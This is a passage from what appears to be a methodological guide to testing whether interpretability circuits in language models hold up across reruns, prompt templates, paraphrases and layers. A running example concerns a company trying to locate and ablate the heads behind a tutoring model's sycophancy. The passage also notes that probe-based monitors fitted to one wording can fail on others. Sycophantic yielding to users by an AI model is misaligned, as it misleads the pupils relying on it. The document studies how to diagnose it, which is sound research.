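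Even a high overlap can be an artifact of how the analysis was done. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that had the same 1,024-head design, but one was trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each checkpoint, they listed the ten heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. On problems that both checkpoints solved, the lists overlapped by 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight of ten heads.

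But many heads had equal counts, and the program had filled the remaining places in numerical order, which made the same heads more likely to appear in both lists. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, using the same models, circuits and counts, the overlap fell to 0.028. A separate analysis without ties at the cutoff gave an overlap of 0.006, close to its chance level of 0.005. Removing the weights it ranked highest did more damage than removing random ones in 16 of 18 cases. The search had therefore found causally important parts in each checkpoint, but no evidence that the two checkpoints used the same heads.

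A high overlap between repeated runs can also mislead when there is no random baseline. Repeating the extraction on a single checkpoint gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between the leading groups of connections, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. The groups' ranking was more repeatable than chance, so the extraction had found something, but the overlap alone barely showed it. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report their tie-breaking rule and random baseline along with the overlap. Although their models were small and their proofs synthetic, anyone who selects top-ranked components can misread the overlap in the same way.

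### Overlap with unrelated tasks

Random circuits are still too easy a comparison, because some components matter for almost everything a model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models of up to 4 billion parameters for circuits on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one. For each example, they took the highest-scoring 10% of heads and MLP blocks, then kept the components that recurred in at least half of the examples.

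With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The choice of scoring method thus affected the list of components more than the choice of task did. (This 0.56 counts heads and MLP blocks in other models, so it is not comparable with the bootstrap average of 0.561 for edges.)

Ablation confirmed that the EAP-IG circuits were not specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. If the tutoring company's search kept returning components like these, the circuits would overlap heavily and ablating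 them would damage performance, but the company would have learned nothing about sycophancy. The company should run the same search on an unrelated task, such as addition, and check that the sycophancy circuits resemble one another much more than they resemble the addition circuit.

Choosing smaller units does not solve the problem. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit, so these circuits were specific. But in the median case, only 3.9% of the neurons important for one example belonged to the task's common circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception among the coarser circuits. Removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks. Specific mechanisms may therefore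 exist for some behaviours, though none of the six tasks required long or multi-step answers.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap can also arise without any fault in the analysis, because a model with redundant paths may contain several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must produce D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and ran three searches per band in five Pythia models.

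The circuits differed between bands, and also between repeats within a band. The researchers ran each circuit on the other bands' prompts and found no reliable sign that it worked better on its own band's prompts. In the four larger models, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the models used different parts for each rule. The tests detected the difference in both structure and function.

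Mahale found the opposite on IOI, where the circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The studies differ in task, models and range of settings, so a team can't assume that either result will hold in a new case. If its circuits overlap little, it has to test whether the circuit found on one sample still works on the others.

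A team that repeats the analysis can look for a stable core in the circuits it finds. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each edge appears across a family of settings and sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component only if its probability of inclusion passes a threshold, and abstains on borderline cases. Its circuits stayed highly stable over 40 repetitions, but those tests used image classifiers. The experiments in *CIRCUS* used short factual prompts on language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. How often an edge appears also depends on which settings the team chose to vary.

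### What each pattern permits

| Result of the repeats | What one may conclude |
|---|---|
| High overlap, low error, and much less overlap with random circuits and unrelated tasks | The named parts are a repeatable finding for these prompts and settings, and a difference between templates would be informative |
| High overlap with unrelated tasks as well | The parts matter to the model, but nothing links them to this behaviour in particular |
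| High overlap, high error | The search is consistent, but its circuit does not explain the behaviour |
| Low overlap, low error, circuits interchangeable | The model has several circuits for the behaviour; only a core that passes its own test deserves to be named |
| Low overlap, low error, interchangeability untested | The behaviour can be reproduced by a small circuit, but the list of parts is arbitrary |
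| Stable on new prompts, unstable under new settings | The claim holds only for the stated settings, which need a justification |
| Low overlap, high error | No claim about a mechanism |

The tutoring company's claim is about four specific heads, so the most useful figure is how often the search finds each one again. Suppose that in 100 repeats it finds three of them 97, 95 and 91 times, and the fourth 38 times (invented numbers). The engineers should then drop the fourth head from the claim and repeat the ablation with the other three, because the published reduction in sycophancy was measured by ablating all four, a set their own search usually does not find.

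## Testing the mechanism across templates and paraphrases

The tutoring company has repeated its search and can name three heads that the search finds almost every time. But every search used the same template, the fixed wording and layout into which the engineers insert each science question. Pupils will not keep to that template. They will write "isn't it B?" or put their guess before the question. The company needs to know whether the same heads still matter when the wording changes and, if they don't, whether the model does the same work with other heads or works in a different way.

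### The procedure

1. Write the templates and fill them all with the same questions. Change one feature at a time, such as the phrasing, the order of the parts, the field labels, the language or the answer format. If a template changes several of these at once and the circuit shifts, nobody can tell which change was responsible.
2. Check that the prompts are equivalent. A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the meaning and the correct answer, and someone who hasn't seen the results should confirm both. "Are you sure?" leaves the right answer to the science question unchanged, but it is not a paraphrase of "I believe the answer is (B)", because it names no answer. It belongs in the test only if the claim covers users who merely express doubt.
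3. Check that the model still shows the behaviour under each template. If it stops giving in to users under one of them, there is no sycophancy there for a circuit to explain.
4. Run the whole search separately for each template, always selecting circuits of the same size, and repeat it on fresh questions to measure the repeat variation within each template.
5. Run each circuit on all the other templates.

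For the last step, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a simple difference:

shortfall from i to j = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here C_i is the circuit found on template i, D_j is a set of test prompts in template j, and f is faithfulness. The formula compares the faithfulness of C_i on D_j with that of C_j, the circuit found on template j itself. Rai et al. count a failure only when C_i's shortfall is larger than the variation they get by resampling the test prompts. In this example, which uses invented numbers, that variation is 0.05.

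| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on A | Faithfulness on B | Faithfulness on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Template B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Template C | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Comparisons down a column of the table are more informative than comparisons along a row, because a drop from 0.90 to 0.35 along a row could also arise if template C were hard for any circuit of that size. On template A, the circuits found on the other templates score 0.03 and 0.04 below A's own circuit, so both transfer. On template C, the gaps are 0.50 and 0.44, so both fail. The circuit from C works on every template, which may mean that it contains what A and B need and something more.

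Pooling the templates and searching once saves time but can hide the difference the test is meant to find. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box (a key in box D, say, and a rose in box C) and must then name the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither circuit worked for the other task. Yet a single circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box questions, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit.

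The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on pooled templates is therefore not evidence that the model uses one mechanism for all of them.

### Same parts, same job, or a different computation

A new template can leave the mechanism unchanged, move the same computation to other parts of the model, or bring in a different computation. Overlap and transfer between templates are not always enough to tell which of these happened.

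| What happened | Overlap between circuits | Transfer | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same parts do the same job | About as high as between repeats on one template | Works in both directions | The parts receive and send the same information |
| Different parts do the same job | Low | May work or fail | Changing the same intermediate step has the same effect under each template |
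| The model computes the answer differently | Low or high | Usually fails in at least one direction | The circuits rely on different cues, or interventions on them have different effects |

A circuit can fail to transfer between templates even when the model performs the same computation on both. To run circuit A on template B, the experimenter replaces the output of everything outside circuit A. If the model uses other heads for the same job on template B, this replacement disables them and circuit A fails. In the indirect object task, the shared step might be detecting that "John" has occurred twice. To test for this, a researcher would have to find the heads that carry this information under each template, patch them, and see whether the answer changes in the same way. Long's triangulation rule, which allows a circuit to have different parts in different languages, depends on checks of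 this kind.

High overlap can also mislead, because two circuits can contain the same heads but pass different information between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. The method starts from the heads and MLP blocks that directly affect the answer. For each head, it then identifies which earlier components made the head attend to a particular word, and along which direction in the model's internal space. These signals are the edges of the circuit, so the method can distinguish two circuits with the same heads when the signals between them differ.

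They applied it to GPT-2 small on indirect object sentences in which the two names came in either order. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers that copy the answer to the output, appeared in the representative circuits for both orders, but the signals that determined where it attended were very different. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, and four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. When the answer comes first, that cue would point to the wrong name, and the head relied on more general signs of parallel structure. A comparison of head lists would have listed this head as unchanged.

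A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so they are suggestive at best. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had descriptions that fitted their strongest examples better than they fitted random text, compared with only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The researchers measured the difference between the signals directly, so it doesn't depend on the descriptions.

### How far circuits follow the template

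Wu and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompts written in several templates. They scored edges by conductance and extracted one circuit per prompt, at a size where faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of its ideal value of 1. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

The high overlap within each group makes this convincing, because an erratic search would have produced circuits that varied within groups too. Wu and colleagues also report that circuits differed between templates for indirect objects and for the greater-than task, and in a second small model, Pythia-160M. But this comparison covers only which edges the circuits contain, and the two groups could still perform the same function with different edges. The paper reports only one case that bears on function. The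 researchers patched a circuit that should have pushed the model towards plural verbs into another prompt, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. This shows that an intervention can have the opposite of its expected effect, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

Rai and colleagues tested function on a much larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, entity binding, addition, and completing a repeated sequence. The variants changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter but kept the rule linking question to answer. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They studied GPT-2 small and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and excluded tasks that a model did badly on. This gave 136 pairs of variants to compare.

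| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 of the 136 pairs, or 32%. The results are less discouraging for generalizing from one template when each direction is counted as a separate test: the circuit passed 172 of 272 tests, or 63%, and few pairs failed in both directions. Entity binding supplied 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe one task. Many of the variants also change more than the wording. A sentence with three people is a harder problem than a sentence with two, and a model might reasonably handle it differently.

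The same caution applies to the study's most striking drop in faithfulness. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The two sets of questions differ in which object they concern, not in their phrasing. This may worry a decision-maker more than a failure under paraphrase, because few people would think to list the position of the relevant fact among the conditions of a claim. A tutor that has to find a fact in a long conversation could have the same problem.

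In the study, overlap was also a weak indicator of transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits transferred, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did. A company that measured overlap but skipped the last step of the procedure would have had almost no way to tell two-way transfer from one-way transfer.

The prompt features that affect the traced circuit also differ between models. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for 15 surface wordings of the indirect object sentence, with the names in both orders, and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and wording had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording. An engineer who relied on the GPT-2 small result and varied only name order would therefore have missed the effect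 of wording in Pythia-160M.

Translation changes the prompt much more, and the distinction between heads and signals is useful again here. Franco and colleagues traced the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The components were largely the same across languages, but some signals were specific to one language. As a result, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The distance between circuits correlated with the syntactic distance between languages (0.83), but this is based on only six language pairs.

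### Labels, answer formats and separators

Some changes are so slight that a developer might not think of them as a new template. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text on a scale from 1 to 5. They first reworded the instruction, changing "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." In a further version, they also renamed the field labels, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". They then searched for the circuit again and compared its 100 highest-ranked edges with those for the original prompt. The first column of figures below gives the overlap between circuits found on two halves of the same data, as a measure of repeat variation.

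| Model and grading task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 77% | 59% | 46% |
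| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence follows from another | 65% | 54% | 43% |

In four of the six rows, rewording the instruction gave a lower circuit overlap than splitting the data, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Feldhus and colleagues therefore slightly understate the effect of rewording when they conclude that it changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. Still, more than half of the edges remained after rewording in every row, and chance overlap was below 7%.

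Renaming the labels reduced the overlap further. The paper puts this additional loss at 10 to 25 points, but the individual results vary more widely than that. With only the top 50 edges, the overlap for Qwen on sentence similarity fell from 62% to 18%, while for Gemma on the same task it didn't fall at all. The version with new labels also rephrased the question again, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. The heads and MLP blocks were more stable than the edges. At 100 edges, their overlap with the original circuit stayed between 51% and 66% after the renaming. Claims about components will therefore tend to remain accurate after a change of labels more often than claims about the connections between them.

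A new answer format is a bigger change, but part of the mechanism can stay the same. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuits for ratings and yes-or-no answers and found that they share a part in the middle and late layers, followed by heads specific to each format. On the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed were common to both formats, 9 were specific to ratings, and 5 were specific to yes-or-no answers.

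To test whether the common part does the same job in both formats, they recorded its activations while the model was giving a top rating and inserted them while it processed a prompt that called for the negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this turned the answer positive in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks, though one of the four had only a few usable cases. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in 96.8% of cases for sentence similarity but only 0.7% for whether one sentence follows from another. The team attributes the failures to the format-specific heads not passing on the transplanted judgement, but acknowledges that the common part may itself behave differently in the two formats. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so in those cases a claim about how the model judges text should specify the answer format.

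Wording can also affect whether a faulty mechanism operates at all. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tests whether models can count how often "apple" occurs in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Venkatesh traced the error to the MLP block in layer 26. According to the logit lens, the state favours the correct answer, 10, before this block and 14 after it. Venkatesh then tried five wordings of the instruction.

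| Wording | Favoured before layer 26's MLP | Favoured after it | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List placed first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simplified | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The block produces the wrong answer under one of the five wordings. Two other wordings lead to a different wrong count, with no visible contribution from the block. Venkatesh's description of the fault as surviving most rewordings is true only in the sense that the model miscounts under three of the five. Someone who tested only the original wording would have concluded that layer 26 causes miscounting in general, and someone who tested only "How many" would have found no fault. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars also restored the right answer.

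These results come from single prompts, so they can't show how often each wording triggers the fault. They also don't identify the trigger. The state entering layer 26 favours 10 under both the original and the "How many" wording, but the block overwrites it only under the original, so some earlier difference between the two must be responsible. Still, one counterexample refutes the claim that this block explains the model's counting errors regardless of wording.

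### Evidence that mechanisms can survive rewording

The indirect object circuit gives some reason for optimism. In 2024, Nainani and colleagues tested it on sentences with extra mentions of a name. They expected it to break because the algorithm its discoverers had described should fail on such sentences. Instead, GPT-2 small reused all of the circuit's heads and added only some connections that fed into them. The set of heads found on other templates therefore carried over to the new sentences, but the original description of the algorithm proved incomplete.

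The clearest case of different parts doing the same job is the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, where the circuits differed but were apparently interchangeable. Low overlap alone would have suggested several mechanisms, but there was probably only one. However, the team varied only the tokens, not the wording around them. Rai and colleagues tested a similar task, sequence completion, and it was the only one on which every circuit transferred. Models may be more likely to use a single mechanism for copying than for finding the right person in a sentence.

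The most encouraging number is the hardest to interpret. Méloux and colleagues report that circuits found on paraphrased prompts overlapped by 0.799 on average, compared with 0.561 for the bootstrap, in which they redrew the same prompts at random. Taken at face value, rewording a prompt disturbs the circuit less than resampling does. (Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper for the opposite message, that paraphrases can yield dramatically different circuits.)

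The bootstrap average includes subject–verb agreement, but the paraphrase average doesn't, because Méloux and colleagues considered those prompts too simple to paraphrase. This doesn't explain the gap between the averages, since agreement had the highest bootstrap overlaps and leaving it out lowers the bootstrap average to about 0.43. The circuits in the two tests also differed in quality. They disagreed with the full model on an average of 15% of prompts under paraphrase and 44% under the bootstrap, or about 38% without the agreement task. Something besides the wording must have differed between the tests, so the figures don't show that paraphrasing is the milder disturbance.

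The overlap of 0.799 is also consistent with the near-zero overlap between templates in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from each prompt. If every paraphrased dataset contains a similar mixture of wordings, each search will return a similar mixture of mechanisms, just as the search on addition and boxes returned both. These circuits can overlap heavily even when the circuits for single templates have little in common. Anyone who reports a high overlap "across paraphrases" in a release file should specify whether each circuit came from one wording or many.

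### Probes fitted to one template

Probes raise the same problem in a simpler form, because the only thing to compare is a direction rather than a whole circuit. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) asked models questions about imaginary situations that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only about half the time. In about 97% of cases, a linear probe on the models' internal state at the end of the prompt recovered the answer that the situation supported.

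They then wrote the questions in five templates: the original wording, a short version, a passive one, an indirect one, and a Chinese translation. They trained a separate probe on each template in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on the others. The table's diagonal gives each probe's accuracy on held-out questions from its own template, and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Probe fitted on | Original | Short | Passive | Chinese | Indirect |
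|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Short | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Passive | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Indirect | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Each probe has an accuracy of at least 0.96 on new questions in the template it was fitted on. When the probes are tested on other templates, their average accuracy falls to 0.672, and 5 of the 20 results are no better than chance. Accuracy also depends on the direction of transfer. The probe fitted on the original wording scores 0.84 on passive questions, while the probe fitted on passive questions scores 0.50 on the original wording. A company that fitted a monitor to one template and checked it on new questions in the same template would expect it to be right 98% of the time, but it would do no better than chance for some users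 who phrase their questions differently.

The information was available under all five wordings, so the finding that the model encodes the answer holds across templates, but the claim that a particular direction encodes it does not. A common direction may still exist, since a probe trained on one template can use any pattern that predicts the answer there. Training on several templates at once would make this less likely. Ding and Zhang trained a probe this way in a related experiment with controlled questions about cause and correlation. It reached 0.917 on questions it hadn't seen, but on one combination of question type and phrasing its accuracy was 0.167, far worse than guessing. An average over templates would have hidden this result, so each template should be scored separately.

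### One circuit per family, or no complete circuit

Researchers who accept that circuits vary with the template still disagree about what to report. Franco and colleagues treat prompts with similar circuits as a family and represent each family by its most typical circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. Rai and colleagues likewise argue for one circuit per mechanism instead of one per task. They propose scoring the edges for each prompt, grouping the prompts by their scores, and then searching for a circuit within each group. Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because different templates trigger different circuits and nobody can list every template. By the same reasoning, nobody can reliably predict what an intervention on a known circuit will do when a user writes something new.

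The bleaker argument has a gap, because an unlimited supply of templates doesn't imply an unlimited supply of circuits. In their own agreement experiment, the templates fell into two groups, as did the 15 wordings that Franco and colleagues used in GPT-2 small. If new templates kept falling into known groups, a short list of circuits could cover a task quite well. This needs to be tested in each model, since the many small clusters in Pythia-160M suggest that the answer will differ between models.

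But reporting by family requires someone to decide which family a new prompt belongs to, and nobody has a dependable rule for this. Rai and colleagues tested their grouping method on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed in both directions. It put the two variants of each pair into different groups, and in four of the seven pairs the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them, compared with two pairs when the prompts were split at random. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than a random split. It can therefore detect a stark difference in mechanism, but it is not yet a way to sort new prompts, which Rai and colleagues leave to future work.

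Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would make "one circuit per task" true by definition, but we still couldn't tell whether a prompt belongs to a task until someone had traced the circuit it engages.

Another solution would be to train models that use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues argue that this should be possible in principle, since a person can solve all versions of such a task with one procedure. They tested sparse models, which are trained with most of their weights at zero and tend to have smaller circuits, on two simple coding tasks. As the models became sparser, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for different tasks, and for one of the two tasks the increase was comparable. The researchers found no strong evidence that sparsity had merged the mechanisms.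 A more likely explanation for the overlap may be that a smaller network has to reuse its parts for everything.

A deployment decision depends heavily on who writes the prompts. If the tutoring app lets pupils choose an answer from a menu and composes the message itself, the company controls the templates and can test every one. It can then report a circuit for each family and does not need a complete circuit for sycophancy. If pupils type freely, the company will always face wordings it has not tested, and the conclusion of Wu and colleagues holds for practical purposes, however many circuits the model really has.

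Chen and colleagues found that the most influential heads stayed largely the same as long as the user named a wrong answer, but most of them changed when the user only expressed doubt. The company might therefore start by treating messages that name an answer as one family and expressions of doubt as another. But shared heads are weak evidence of transfer, so the engineers would still have to ablate their three heads under each of the 12 templates and publish the 12 results separately. They have no mechanism to report for messages such as "Are you sure?" until they repeat the search on those messages.

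## Testing the mechanism at different readout depths

The tutoring company's draft claim covers ablation in layers 9 to 13 of a 32-layer model. Its engineers chose those layers because the search returned heads there, and they don't know what they would have found in earlier or later layers. Readout depth, the layer at which someone reads or changes the model's internal state, can alter a result as much as a new template.

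If a pupil writes "I believe the answer is (B)", a probe can detect the B at the letter's position from the first layer, because the letter is part of the input. Attention heads in later layers may then copy the opinion to the position where the model writes its answer. After that, changing the state at the pupil's letter is too late to affect the answer. An earlier change can also fail, because later layers can attend to the pupil's message again and restore the original value.

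### Readable, causal and correctable layers

A layer is readable if a probe or the logit lens can recover the information from it. It is causal if changing its state changes the answer, and correctable if a change there removes the unwanted behaviour without disrupting the model's other behaviour. A layer can be readable without being causal, or causal without being correctable, so each property needs its own measurement.

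In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found two models that differ in this way. They gave the models arithmetic problems, each with a proposed answer from a tool or a user. For 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, a proposed answer of 137 passes a quick check of the last digit, whereas 138 fails it. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, they could read from the internal state whether a wrong answer passed such a check. The readout scored 0.840 in Llama and 0.752 in Gemma, against about 0.47 with shuffled labels.

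They then pushed each model's state along the direction that carried this distinction. In Gemma, this moved the answer 4.3 times as far as a random push of the same size on one set of problems, and 7.5 times as far on another. In Llama, it moved the answer slightly less than the random push did. The null result in Llama could have come from picking the wrong layer, so they repeated the test at layers throughout both models. Eighteen layers in the upper part of Gemma passed the test's thresholds, and the largest movement was 4.102. The largest movement at any layer in Llama was 0.186. The sweep makes it much more credible that Llama does not use this direction, although it might use the same information in some other form.

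Earlier work had already shown a gap between causal and correctable layers. Researchers used to patch activations to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, then edit the weights there to replace it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the patching results gave no insight into which layer was best to edit. Edits also worked in layers where patching had not located the fact. In one variant of the task, the patching results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better. These edits changed weights permanently, so the result does not carry over directly to switching off heads. It is still a good reason to test a correction at several depths instead of assuming that it belongs where patching has its largest effect.

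### The procedure

1. Split the questions into a development set and a test set, and keep every version of a question in the same set.
2. Sweep all the layers on the development set. At each layer, record what a probe can read, how far a change moves the answer, and how well the model still does its task after the change. Cover every token position that might matter, and include a random change of the same size.
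3. Choose a layer, write it down, and run the test set once at that layer.
4. Publish the whole curve with its uncertainty. A peak alone doesn't reveal whether the neighbouring layers did just as well.
5. Repeat the sweep for each template and each model version. The best layer may move, and a probe direction fitted to one template may fail on another at the same depth.

Researchers can disagree about how to choose the layer in step 3. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) argues against choosing it by the outcome of the intervention, because anyone who finds the layer where an edit works and then reports that it works there has searched for the result they report. The study tested whether models that had followed a misleading hint, such as an expert's supposed view that the answer is (X), draw on the hint again when they explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by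 how well a linear fit recovered the option named in the hint, using only development data.

In the three main models, this rule picked layer 2 or 3, where the fit explained 94 to 97% of the variation. But erasing the direction at that layer shifted the explanation at most 0.28% as much as changing the hint did, and a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. Eftekharizadeh points out that a rule based on readability favours early layers whether or not the model uses the information there, because the state at those layers still closely resembles the words of the prompt.

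Results from a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, show why the final test needs fresh questions. The erasure had an effect of 0.18% on the data used to settle the design, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test data, the effect was −0.06%, with an interval that included zero.

The company wants to correct a behaviour, so a rule that selects layers where the mechanism can be read but changing it has no effect is of little use. Choosing the layer by the size of the effect is defensible, as long as the engineers use only the development set to choose it, make the choice before they look at the test set, and report the effect of a random change at the same layer alongside the effect of the real one.

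### Information that moves between positions

A sweep over layers can miss the mechanism if it covers only one token position. Kawada and Kellis took 108 problems on which the proposed answer affected what Llama-3.1-8B did. They patched in the state from a run that had shown a different number, both at the position where the proposed answer appeared in the prompt and at the position where the model was about to write its own. They measured how much each patch shifted the balance between the wrong answer and the right one.

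In Llama's lower layers, only the patch at the proposed answer had much effect. Its effect faded through the upper layers as the other patch's effect grew, and the two curves crossed at layer 25.25 of 32, or 79% of the model's depth. Most of the transfer took place between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen3-8B the curves crossed at a similar relative depth, near layer 29 of 36, or 81%, but reusing Llama's layers 20 to 28 in Qwen moved the probability in the wrong direction.

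Patching the position of the model's own answer flipped only 19% of the answers at any layer, so the crossing is not a point where the decision can be switched. A team that reported "the answer is settled at layer 25" would be right about where influence passes from one position to the other, but a correction there would fail on most of these problems.

The result also depends on which attention connections the researchers cut. The early layers mattered more than layers 20 to 28 when Kawada and Kellis stopped every later position from attending to the proposed answer, but less when they stopped only the answer position from attending to it. Both results held on 120 new problems. Two teams could therefore each report their own experiment correctly and still name different layers for the same mechanism in the same model.

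The result changed again with longer answers. On systems of linear equations, where the answer was thirteen tokens long and followed a long scaffold in the prompt, blocking attention to the original position removed only 2.5% of the proposed answer's influence in Llama and 24% in Qwen. By then the model could read the proposed answer from later copies. The tutor's pupils may repeat their guess over several messages, which would create the same difficulty for a correction aimed at one position.

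### Values that do not survive to the answer

Researchers often patch at one layer and read the result at a later one. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) shows that the two depths have to be varied separately. The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, has 64 layers. Each prompt contained a table that assigned a symbol to each of four languages, followed by a passage in one of them, and asked for the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri patched the last few positions of the prompt with the state from a prompt whose passage was in another language. If the patch transferred the new language, the model should look it up in the original prompt's table and give its symbol.

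| Layer patched | New language still readable in later layers | Extra choices of the matching symbol | Accuracy on the original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | – | 0.92 |
| 33 | No | None detected | – |
| 36 | About half the maximum | 11 percentage points | 0.81 |
| 39 | About the maximum | 23 to 40 points across layers 39 to 45 | 0.55 |
| 42 | About the maximum | (same range) | 0.53 |
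| 48 | – | – | 0.19 |

A language inserted at layer 33 had disappeared when Mazaheri read the later layers. Mazaheri favours the explanation that the layers above the patch attended again to the passage, which was still in its original language, and recomputed the old value. Other explanations, such as a mismatch with the surrounding activations, predict the same loss. Hiding the passage after the patch could distinguish these explanations, but Mazaheri did not run that experiment.

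Patches at high layers fail for a different reason. Some loss of accuracy is intended, because a model that has adopted the new language no longer gives the original symbol. But at layer 48 accuracy fell below the 0.25 expected from guessing, and Mazaheri concludes that patches this late replace the model's entire final computation. Mazaheri considers only the results from layers 36 to 42 interpretable, and layer 36 still failed the strictest check for damage caused by the patch itself.

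The usable range in Qwen ran from 56 to 66% of the model's depth. In Gemma-4-31B, the only interpretable result came from a similar relative depth, at layer 37 of 62 (60%). Llama-3.1-8B had no interpretable layer, because it solved only 61% of the original problems and the patches that had an effect reduced its accuracy to 34% or less. A sweep therefore needs a model that already does the task well.

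The choice of source prompts also affects the curve. In a related object-tracking task, Mazaheri tested 42 components with four random pairings of source and target prompts. The pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 components with a significant effect, and only 14 components had a significant effect in all four. Most of the unstable results came from single heads, the kind of component the tutoring company wants to name.

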